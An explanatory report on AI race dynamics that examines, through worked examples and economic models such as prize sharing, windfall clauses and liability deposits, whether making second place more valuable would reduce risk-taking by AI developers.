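# Making second place in AI more valuable: would it reduce risk-taking by AI developers?

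## What the prize curve is and why it might drive risk

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build AI systems far more capable than today's. This competition can make them less careful. A company that fears finishing behind its rivals may shorten its safety tests or bet on a technical approach it understands poorly. The strength of this temptation depends partly on how much second place is worth.

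The *prize curve* is the payoff, in profit, influence and security, that a developer expects from finishing first, second, third and so on. In the extreme case, a *winner-take-all* contest, first place gets everything. *Flattening* the curve means narrowing the gap between the payoff for first place and the payoffs for lower places. The *runner-up share* is the fraction of the total gains that goes to the developer who finishes second. Policies that raise this share might weaken a developer's reason to hurry, but they might also backfire, for example by drawing more companies into the race.

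### Why first place might pay far more than second

Training a large AI model costs a great deal before any customer pays for it. The developer with the most customers can spread that cost over more of them, which leaves it more money for the next model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that such economies of scale may concentrate the market over time. They add that if AI came to do all cognitive work, the market for these models would be the entire economy.

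Korinek and Vipra's own account of the market shows that a technical lead can be short-lived. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. OpenAI still led in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its having been first. It has since lost the revenue lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion.

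Customers may find it hard to leave the firm they started with. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that business customers complain of high switching costs. It also describes a loop in which more users bring more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that an early entrant can buy up scarce hardware, data and talent before its competitors do.

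A third advantage, unlike the first two, is specific to AI. AI systems can speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so a small lead might grow by itself. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that people are still better at choosing which problems to work on. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he sees a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

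Military advantage could make the curve even steeper. Askell and colleagues imagine a company whose tools for cyberattack and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rules out a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Against racing to AGI*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any cognitive task a person can), questions whether the winner of such a race could completely dominate the losers.

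The steepness of the curve is therefore uncertain. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. The race may also have no finishing line, so that the leader has to keep working to stay ahead. *Pause from behind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that second place would keep a "consolation prize" if progress were slow and defence were easier than attack. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Two or three firms could divide a market of that size, so its size does not settle how steep the curve will be.

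### A worked example

Suppose two evenly matched labs compete for gains worth 100 in total. If both do their full safety work, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one lab skips some of this work, its chance rises to 60%.

With a 100/0 split, skipping the work raises the lab's expected payoff from 50 to 60. With a 60/40 split, skipping it raises the expected payoff only from 50 (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40) to 52 (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). In general, the gain from skipping the work equals the extra chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the first and second prizes. Here the extra chance is ten percentage points in both cases, but the gap falls from 100 to 20. The extra chance depends on *contest decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of taking the top prize.

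In this version of the example, each lab that skips safety work creates a 5% chance of a disaster that wipes out both labs' payoffs. The table gives one lab's expected payoff in each situation.

| What the two labs do | 100/0 split | 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| This lab skips safety work, its rival is careful | 57 | 49.4 |
| This lab is careful, its rival skips safety work | 38 | 45.6 |
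| Both skip safety work | 45.1 | 45.1 |

With the 100/0 split, each lab does better by skipping the work whatever its rival does, so both skip it and end up with 45.1 instead of 50. With the 60/40 split, each lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, but only by a thin margin that depends on the 5% added risk of disaster. Against a careful rival, a lab would still skip the work under the 60/40 split if that risk were below about 4%, and would be careful under the 100/0 split if it were above about 17%. This change in the split alters the decision only when the risk is between those two figures.

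Flattening the prize curve affects trailing and leading labs differently. A trailing lab with a 20% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 20 under the 100/0 split and 44 under the 60/40 split, so flattening gives it much more to lose in a disaster. If haste would raise its chance to 30%, the added risk it would accept falls from 33% to about 4%. The leader has less to lose, because its expected payoff falls from 80 to 56. But it also has less to gain by hurrying, and in this example that effect is larger. The added risk it would accept to raise its chance from 80% to 90% falls from 11% to about 3%.

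### The idea in AI governance

Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, gave this reasoning a general form. They define a technological race as one in which companies value second place less than first, and third less than second. A company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and "defects" if it does not. Let *p* be the probability that it assigns to its rival cooperating. Cooperation is rational when

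*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*,

where *a* is the payoff when both cooperate, *b* the payoff from cooperating alone, *c* the payoff from defecting alone and *d* the payoff when both defect. Five things then favour cooperation: trust in the rival (a high *p*), a large shared gain (a high *a*), little to lose by being the only careful one (a high *b*), little to gain by being the only careless one (a low *c*), and a heavy shared loss when nobody is careful (a low *d*).

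Askell and colleagues argue that a large difference between winning and losing worsens the problem by lowering *b* and raising *c*. In the worked example, moving from 100/0 to 60/40 raises *b* from 38 to 45.6 and lowers *c* from 57 to 49.4, while *a* and *d* do not change. After the change, a lab does not need to trust its rival at all. In a footnote, they mention agreements to distribute the winner's economic gains as one way to make cooperation easier.

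They also ask why drug companies, which profit from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive in that industry. The prize curve is thus one of several influences on how cautious developers are, and a government could make carelessness more expensive without changing the curve.

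Versions of the argument circulated earlier. The Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement by AI researchers and others, asked developers to cooperate so as to avoid "corner cutting on safety standards". The psychologist Joshua Greene, commenting on this principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), said that racing at the expense of safety makes sense only for someone who expects a disproportionate share of the benefits. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts) expected the first developers to gain large advantages, perhaps all of the winnings, and called for formal models of how rewards and penalties would change behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly close to winner-take-all, with every company investing less in safety than it would like.

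Not everyone accepts that competition works against safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei thinks competition both harms and helps safety. He calls the competitive race to the bottom "very real", but says that other companies take much more interest in a responsible practice once a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

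### Three kinds of risk-taking

*Haste* is a form of risk-taking in which a developer cuts testing or safety work to arrive sooner. The worked example is about haste, and so is the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even at the highest level of private risk.

*Gambling* is a form of risk-taking in which a developer chooses a project or strategy with a wider spread of possible results. Suppose the second of three labs can either keep its place for certain or try an untested method that has a 20% chance of putting it first and otherwise drops it to third. If first place takes the whole prize of 100, the gamble is worth 20 on average and staying second is worth nothing. If the prize is instead split 60, 40 and 0, the gamble is worth 12 and staying second is worth 40, so the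 lab has less reason to gamble. The flatter split gives the third-place lab more reason to gamble, because a method with a 30% chance of lifting it to second is now worth 12, when it was worth nothing under winner-take-all.

*Shared hazard* is the danger that one developer's conduct imposes on all developers and on everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a catastrophe at any lab as destroying every lab's stake, while each lab counts only its own part of the loss. Flattening the prize curve does not remove this problem. In the worked example with a 60/40 split, a lab would still accept a 3% risk of disaster to raise its expected payoff slightly, even though the two labs together would lose and the public would bear a danger it never agreed to.

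Research on tournaments is mostly about gambling, while research on patent races is about speed and usually leaves out any danger to bystanders. Evidence that flatter prizes discourage gambling is therefore only weak evidence that they discourage haste.

### Four ways to change the payoffs

"Making second place more valuable" can describe different policies. One redistributes a fixed total, as in the move from 100/0 to 60/40. Another uses outside money to guarantee a minimum, so that the winner keeps 100 and the loser receives 40. A third shrinks the top prize, for example through a government tax that leaves 20 for the winner and nothing for the loser. The table compares them for two evenly matched labs, using the same ten-point advantage from skipping safety work.

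| Payoffs | First / second | Total | Gain from skipping safety work, before counting disaster | Highest added disaster risk a lab would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100 / 0 | 100 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Redistribution | 60 / 40 | 100 | 2 | 3.8% |
| Guaranteed minimum | 100 / 40 | 140 | 6 | 7.9% |
| Smaller top prize | 20 / 0 | 20 | 2 | 16.7% |

In the last row, shrinking the prize does not change the risk a lab would accept, because it reduces what the lab gains by hurrying and what it stands to lose in the same proportion. A smaller prize does lower the acceptable risk if the lab would also lose something unrelated to the prize in a disaster, such as its existing business. With an extra loss of 20, the acceptable risk is 12.5% at the full prize and about 6% at the smaller one.

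The fourth change narrows the *capability gap*, the distance between the developers' technology, without changing the payoffs. Suppose that a leader far ahead wins 90% of the time if careful and 92% if hasty. In a winner-take-all contest, it would accept an added disaster risk of only about 2%. If a rival catches up, so that haste again adds ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%, it would accept 16.7%. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close. Complete and permanent equality might have the opposite effect, since labs in Gan's model slow down if they all publish their findings immediately and none can get ahead.

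### Hopes, worries and candidate policies

The main hope is that a flatter curve gives each lab less to gain by hurrying and more to lose in a disaster. One worry is that a better reward for losing attracts more entrants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms raises both total speed and risk, although in a different model Polborn (2025) finds that additional players become less reckless. Labs sure of a good payoff might also put less effort into both safety and research, and labs near the bottom might start gambling for second place. Finally, helping the runner-up might produce a closer race, in which small advantages matter more.

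Four kinds of policy could raise the value of second place. Developers could share gains through licences, profit-sharing or a *windfall clause*, an advance commitment to give away or share profits above a very high threshold. This redistributes the winnings if rivals receive the money, but only shrinks the top prize if the money goes elsewhere. Antitrust authorities could stop a leader from shutting out competitors or require it to license its technology, which might also narrow the capability gap. Governments could divide a purchase among two or more suppliers, known as a *split award*. This redistributes a fixed budget or, if governments spend extra to keep a second supplier in business, acts as a guaranteed minimum. Governments could also give trailing labs access to compute, the chips and data centres needed to develop AI, which would improve those labs' prospects and bring competitors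 closer together without changing the prize for any place.

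## Models of when to deploy: what a guaranteed share for the loser does

In the worked example, a lab either did its full safety work or skipped a fixed amount of it. Real developers can also choose how much to skip and how long to wait before releasing a system. Economists and philosophers have modelled both choices, and several of their models include what the loser receives.

### Choosing a level of safety

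*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect on the risk.

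A team receives 1 if its own system works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works. Here *e* is "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). Enmity can reflect hostility between teams, but if the payoffs are money, it is the gap between the first and second prizes as a fraction of the first. A 100/0 split gives an enmity of 1, and a 60/40 split gives one third.

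Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e*, so the team gains ε·*s·e*/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

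*s* = μ/(*e·n*),

or at full safety if this figure exceeds 1. Halving enmity therefore doubles safety, up to the maximum. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% under winner-take-all and 25% under a 60/40 split. It reaches zero at a split of about 57/43.

Flattening does less if the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ, and staying second is worth (1 − *e*)·*s*. The second team does not try to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, this is 0.2 under winner-take-all and 0.6 under a 60/40 split. Averaged over all possible leads, with two teams and μ = 0.5 as before, the chance of disaster falls only from 83% to 52%.

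### Adding a windfall clause

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add profit-sharing to this model. The winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. Write *v* for the value that a firm places on a donated dollar, compared with a dollar of its own. Winner and losers get the same satisfaction from the donations, so they differ only over the part that the winner keeps. The clause has the same effect on safety as multiplying enmity by

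(1 − τ)/(1 − τ + τ·*v*).

If firms place no value on the donations (*v* = 0), this factor is 1 and nothing changes, just as the smaller top prize changed nothing in the previous section. A clause that pays charities would therefore do little for safety unless the competing firms cared about them.

If firms value a donated dollar at half of one they keep, the leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety only from 0.2, the winner-take-all level, to 0.3 by pledging half the prize. Full safety requires a pledge of about 89% of the prize. The leader still gains from that pledge, because its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.56 once it no longer faces an 80% chance of disaster. It would gain from pledging enough for full safety as long as it valued a donated dollar at more than about 17 cents.

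Bova and colleagues also consider firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In their main example, where the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23%, firms gain by pledging the entire windfall if they value a donated dollar at least roughly 60% as much as a dollar of their own profit. They gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. A firm so far ahead that it already takes every precaution gains nothing from a clause and loses the money it pledges.

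These results depend on two conditions. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits while a rival keeps racing. The firms must also expect the winner to pay, so the clause's legal design would have to account for a winner that had become powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

### Releasing first

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) asks when a developer will release a system that might be unsafe. The answer depends on *preemption*, acting early because a rival would otherwise act first.

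Two identical players can each release an AI system worth *V*. The system is safe with probability π. Releasing it costs *I*, and an unsafe system costs each player *D*, whoever released it. The runner-up share is *S*. The player who releases first, the leader, expects

(1 − *S*)·π·*V* − (1 − π)·*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects

*S*·π·*V* − (1 − π)·*D*.

A player releases as soon as leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)·*D* appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)·π·*V* − *I*, which becomes positive when *V* passes

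*I*/((1 − 2*S*)·π).

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold. If π = 0.8, *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and the winner takes everything, the threshold is 12.5. If the system is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player would rather lead. If *D* rises to 1,000, the expected losses become 194 and 200, so leading is still better by 6.

In this example the leader breaks even only when the system is worth 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players release a system even though they expect to lose from it. The best threshold for the two players together is higher, at 62.5, because it includes the damage to both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds a related result in a different model, where firms in a large enough market race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

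Sharing the prize raises the release threshold, slowly at first and then very fast.

| Runner-up share | Value at which a player releases | Value at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 68.2 |

A share of 20% does not narrow the suicide region at all. It delays release a little, but it also takes money from the leader, who then needs a more valuable system to break even. At 40% the region disappears, and the players release exactly when it is best for the two of them together. Tan's general formula for this critical share is

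*S\** = (1 − π)·*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)·*D*).

As *D* grows, the critical share approaches one half, so only near-equal sharing is enough for the worst disasters. The critical share is 48.8% if each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster and 49.9% if each would lose 10,000. A 40% share, which was exactly right for the smaller disaster, would be far too low in both cases. With that share and *D* = 1,000, the players would still release at 62.5, although the best threshold is 512.5.

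If the loser is guaranteed exactly 50%, a player would always prefer its rival to release first and bear the release cost. Tan accepts the risk of setting the share too high, reasoning that a delayed benefit, unlike a global catastrophe, is a limited loss.

### How far to trust the critical share

Sharing works by shrinking the advantage of leading until it no longer covers the cost of release, not by making the players take the catastrophe into account. Whoever sets the share must therefore know *D*, π and *I*, and a mistake can put the threshold far from the best one. If systems are actually safe only 60% of the time, a 40% share produces a threshold of 83 when the best one is 150.

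The release cost matters just as much. AI developers pay for most of the research and training before they decide whether to release, so the remaining cost may be small. With *I* = 1 instead of 10, a 40% share leads players to release at 6.25, while the best threshold is 51.25. The critical share is then 48.8%, even though the disaster is no worse.

Tan's optimum also leaves out everyone except the two players. If a disaster caused the rest of the world a loss of 800, in addition to the players' loss of 200, the best threshold would be 262.5 and the critical share about 47.6%.

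A promised share also has to be believable. If a player thinks the winner is only 80% likely to keep the promise, a promised half is worth 40%, which is just enough in the main example. With *D* = 1,000, players would need to be almost 98% sure that the winner would honour an equal split. Tan assumes that the winner of the race gains overwhelming military and economic power, which is why the loser needs a guarantee and why it would be hard to enforce.

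The assumption that the players are evenly matched also matters. A lab that knows its rival cannot release anything for a year has no need to preempt it and can wait until release is worthwhile in its own right. Tan accepts this, but adds that a trailing lab might rush out an unsafe system if it sees its rival about to succeed, and therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

The most questionable step is cancelling *D*, which depends on what happens when a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival releases immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. If waiting might instead lead the rival to wait, or give either side time to make its system safer, the catastrophe would again affect the player's decision.

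Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing side wins, or pause, with no risk if the pausing side wins. The winner of a safe race receives 1 and the loser 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. For evenly matched states that are fairly certain what it takes to build the technology, their formulas give these thresholds:

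| Winner's advantage | Cost of catastrophe above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner-take-all) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Costs are expressed as multiples of the value of a safe win. In this model, a worse catastrophe does deter racing, and a better payoff for the loser lowers the catastrophe cost at which deterrence begins. Roussel and colleagues get this result because a state that pauses can no longer cause the disaster.

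In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Tan's objection to an earlier model of this type, that it describes a choice made before the race begins while in an actual race the rival is already moving, therefore does not apply. The firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a steadily improving standard of safety. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race, meaning that at least one would do better by changing course. A firm that stops can count on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

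Fudenberg and Koh also give a reason for caution about reducing the harm that rivals do to each other's profits. In their model, a firm's profits grow with its own progress at a rate α and shrink with its rival's progress at a rate β. Suppose the danger is constant whenever the firms are ahead of the safety standard. They then do better by keeping pace with that standard than by racing together only if the danger exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed at which safety improves. Reducing β raises this threshold, because firms gain more from advancing together when each one's progress hurts the other less. A lower β is not the same as a larger runner-up share, but the two could easily go together, for instance if each firm licensed its technology to the other.

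### The saviour premium

A developer may want to win because it thinks its rivals are careless. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In the model, a player believes that its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂. The advantage of leading becomes

[(1 − *S*)·π₁ − *S*·π₂]·*V* − *I* + *D*·(π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium" and derives it for a winner-take-all race. Sharing the prize does not remove this term, because it does not contain *S*. Promising a player 40% of the profits does not reassure it if it expects its rival to cause a catastrophe.

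The premium can be large even if the difference in confidence is small. If each player in the main example puts its rival's chance of being safe at 80% and its own at 85%, the premium is 5, and the release threshold under a 40% share falls from 62.5 to about 26. If each puts its own chance at 90% instead, the premium is 10, which cancels the cost of release, so each would release a system of any positive value, with or without the share. At most one player can be right in believing that it is safer than its rival.

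The premium also makes the decision depend on *D* again, but in the wrong direction, because the worse a player thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to get ahead of a rival it distrusts. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, which many people expect to act as a warning, could speed up the race. Shared evidence about how safe each lab's system is would address the premium more directly than money would, since it could narrow the difference between π₁ and π₂.

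This result also depends on the rival being about to release. A lab that could persuade its rival to wait, or help it become safer, could prevent the disaster without winning.

### Liability posted in advance

Tan's alternative to sharing is to make the leader pay for unsafe releases. Before releasing a system, a developer would hand over money to an independent custodian, or issue a catastrophe bond, and would get the money back only if the release proved safe. The follower posts nothing, so this cost does not cancel. If the leader posts an amount *B* and loses it when its system fails, the release threshold becomes

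(*I* + (1 − π)·*B*)/((1 − 2*S*)·π).

In a winner-take-all race, the threshold reaches the two players' joint optimum when *B* is twice *D*, which means a deposit of 200 in the main example. Combining liability with sharing can also achieve this. A 20% share with a deposit of 100 gives the same threshold of 62.5.

Tan's account of when the developer loses the deposit is inconsistent. In the formula, the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Elsewhere, Tan proposes taking it from any developer who releases a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule, a developer without a certificate would certainly lose the deposit, so a deposit of 40 would be enough instead of 200.

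The table below compares the policies when players distrust each other. Each policy starts from the same threshold of 62.5, and the rival's chance of being safe stays at 80%.

| How safe a player thinks its own system is | 40% runner-up share | Deposit of 200, lost if the system fails | Deposit of 40, lost if the system has no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (same as rival) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
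| 85% | 26.3 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

Overconfidence weakens liability less than it weakens sharing. A developer that loses its deposit only in a failure will discount that penalty if it thinks failure is unlikely. The certificate rule does best because an overconfident developer cannot discount its penalty this way.

No company or government could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and Tan accepts that liability suits disasters that society would survive. Smaller deposits would still delay release somewhat. Liability also doesn't shrink the top prize, so a developer might accept losing the deposit to gain dominance. Tan therefore sees sharing and liability as complements.

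### When late movers learn from early ones

In Tan's game the follower learns nothing by watching the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can learn from each other. Each firm either releases its system in the first period or tests it privately and decides in the second whether to release it. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays a penalty and withdraws it. If one firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market, and a firm that enters later gets the rest, which is the runner-up share.

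Suppose that a safe system earns 1 in each period if one firm has the whole market, an unsafe one costs its owner 1, and the chance of its being unsafe is 55%. The firms use such similar methods that their systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and private testing would reveal which. Releasing early loses 0.10 on average, so the two firms together do best by waiting. But a firm that goes first also gains a larger market later:

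- With a latecomer's share of 10%, this gain is worth 0.18. Both firms release early, whatever they expect of each other.
- With 30%, the gain is 0.09. A firm will not go early alone, but if both go they split the initial loss and each loses only 0.05. Each firm therefore releases early if it expects the other to, which Choi, Jeon and Menicucci call a race driven by "fear of missing out".
- With 40%, the gain is 0.045, and both firms wait.

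Flattening prevents the rush here, but a modest amount of it leaves the outcome to the firms' expectations.

Raising the latecomer's share can also produce too much waiting. Suppose now that a system has a 60% chance of being unsafe and that private tests catch only 75% of unsafe systems, so a release can reveal dangers that testing missed. Each firm expects to earn 0.10 if both release early and about 0.07 if both wait. With a latecomer's share of 10%, both release early. With a share of 40%, a firm that waits while its rival releases early expects to earn 0.16, and the rival expects only 0.04. Each firm would rather let the other release first, so both wait and earn less than if both had released early.

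This delay hurts the firms, but not necessarily the public. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe system would do enough damage to society, and the two periods matter about equally, it is best if neither firm releases early. The value of learning from a rival's release also depends on their assumption that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system before it does further harm, since nobody could use the lesson after an irreversible catastrophe.

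Choi and colleagues recommend weakening the first mover's advantage, for example through public support for AI models that anyone can download and run. They doubt governments can weaken it enough, because fear of missing out can keep a race going even when each firm would prefer that both wait. In such cases, they favour direct rules on when a firm may release a system.

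## Models of how fast labs develop: prize size, decisiveness and new entrants

How long a lab takes to build an AI system depends partly on how it uses its compute. In Gan's model, each of *N* labs chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the lab uses the rest to serve customers. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

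A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, Π. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*^κ, so κ measures how decisive the contest is. Every lab keeps a business worth *B* whether or not it wins, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all the businesses. Going slower can make a catastrophe less likely because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before each advance. In the calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

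The winner therefore receives *B* + Π and each of the others receives *B*. Gan summarises this prize curve by the prize's share of the industry's total value,

π = Π/(Π + *N·B*),

which is also the gap between first place and the other places as a fraction of the total. (In Tan's model, π stood for the probability that a system is safe.) It is 1 under winner-take-all and 0 if every lab receives the same. As in the worked example, shrinking every payoff in proportion leaves each lab's choice as it was.

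### What a month's delay costs a lab

Suppose all the labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. It loses a fraction *r* of its payoff by waiting, where *r* is the monthly discount rate. The delay also lowers its chance of winning, which was 1/*N*, by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this reduction by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected payoff of Π/*N* + *B* gives a further proportional loss of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

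In return, the lab gets a safer race. Let *V* be the hazard that a month's delay would remove if every lab took it. Hazard here adds up over the whole race, and while it is small, 0.01 of it is about a 1% chance of catastrophe. One lab's delay removes only *V*/*N*. The lab therefore accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or

*V* ≥ *N·r* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle for slowing down. If the labs could agree on a common speed, their hurdle would be only *r*, because a shared delay removes the whole of *V* without changing any lab's chance of winning.

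Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common speed. The 7.5% comes from the contest and is proportional to both κ and π, so halving the decisiveness of the contest would lower the hurdle as much as halving the gap between the prizes.

### Halving the gap between first place and the rest

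The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the number of companies (three), the length of a race at full speed (18 months) and the chance of catastrophe (75%) from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into research. The resulting contest is only moderately decisive, since a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

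| Split among three labs | π | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Length of race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83/8/8 | 0.75 | 12 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 67/17/17 | 0.50 | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 50/25/25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |
| Equal, or no reward for speed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Any split, with a common speed | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

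Moving from a 67/17/17 split to 50/25/25 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Gan finds that making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5% lowers it only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

The very low research shares in the table deserve some suspicion, because the payoffs leave out what labs earn from customers along the way. A three-year delay would cost a company that relied on each new model for its revenue much more than 0.25% a month. But the low shares are less drastic than they look. Compute doubles every six months, so a slow lab has far more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, and cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays arrival by only about four months.

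The benefit of flattening also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing, a slower race would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. In that case, neither racing labs nor labs with a common speed would slow down in the calibration.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 6% under a common speed, and removing the contest closes 91% of that gap. That share depends on what else has already changed, so it doesn't by itself show that the prize curve is nearly the whole problem.

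Labs also hurry because each ignores the harm that its speed does to its rivals' stakes. If each lab had to count this harm in full while still competing for the prize, research would fall to 3.1% of compute and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the original difference. Averaged over the two possible orders of making these changes, the contest's share is 65%.

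The prize for winning and the harm that labs don't bear multiply each other's effect on risk-taking. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs a safety benefit three times as large as a lab that counts all of it before it will give up the same private advantage, such as a better chance at the prize. Narrowing the gap between first and second prize would therefore reduce risk-taking most where labs bear little of the harm they cause, and less where liability already makes them pay for it.

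The result weakens further if the race is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the difference if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average. The hurdle starts at about 1.7% a month, and halving π lowers it to about 1.2%, a fall of 28%, compared with 45% in the main case. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for rivals are enough to make labs spend more than half their compute on research, without any contest.

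Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. These estimates are not for a race at full speed, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a lab whose leaders believed a figure that low would have reason to hurry even if every place carried the same prize.

### Publishing every finding at once

Labs can lose the incentive to outpace each other even if the prizes stay the same. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier, and a lab that does more research speeds up its rivals as much as itself. Each of the *N* labs then wins with probability 1/*N*, however fast it works.

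Immediate publication also makes each lab take account of the whole hazard. With three labs, an increase in one lab's research moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same increase by all three. The time saved and the hazard added are both a third as large, so each lab weighs them in the same proportion as the whole industry would. The hurdle falls to *r*, and average research falls to the 0.06% that the labs would choose together, compared with 0.33% when only the contest is removed.

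The result applies to complete and immediate sharing of research, which is a much stronger condition than letting outsiders use a finished model. Actual publication would fall short of that condition. If a lab published each advance three months late, its head start would still multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.25. A lab could also keep some research to itself, and published findings would reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

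### When a better second place attracts new labs

If a better reward for losing attracts more labs, they could undo the benefit of flattening, because the number of labs, *N*, appears in both terms of the hurdle formula. With π held at 0.25, the hurdle is 4.5% a month for three labs, 6.6% for four and 8.75% for five, so two new entrants would push it above the original 8.25%.

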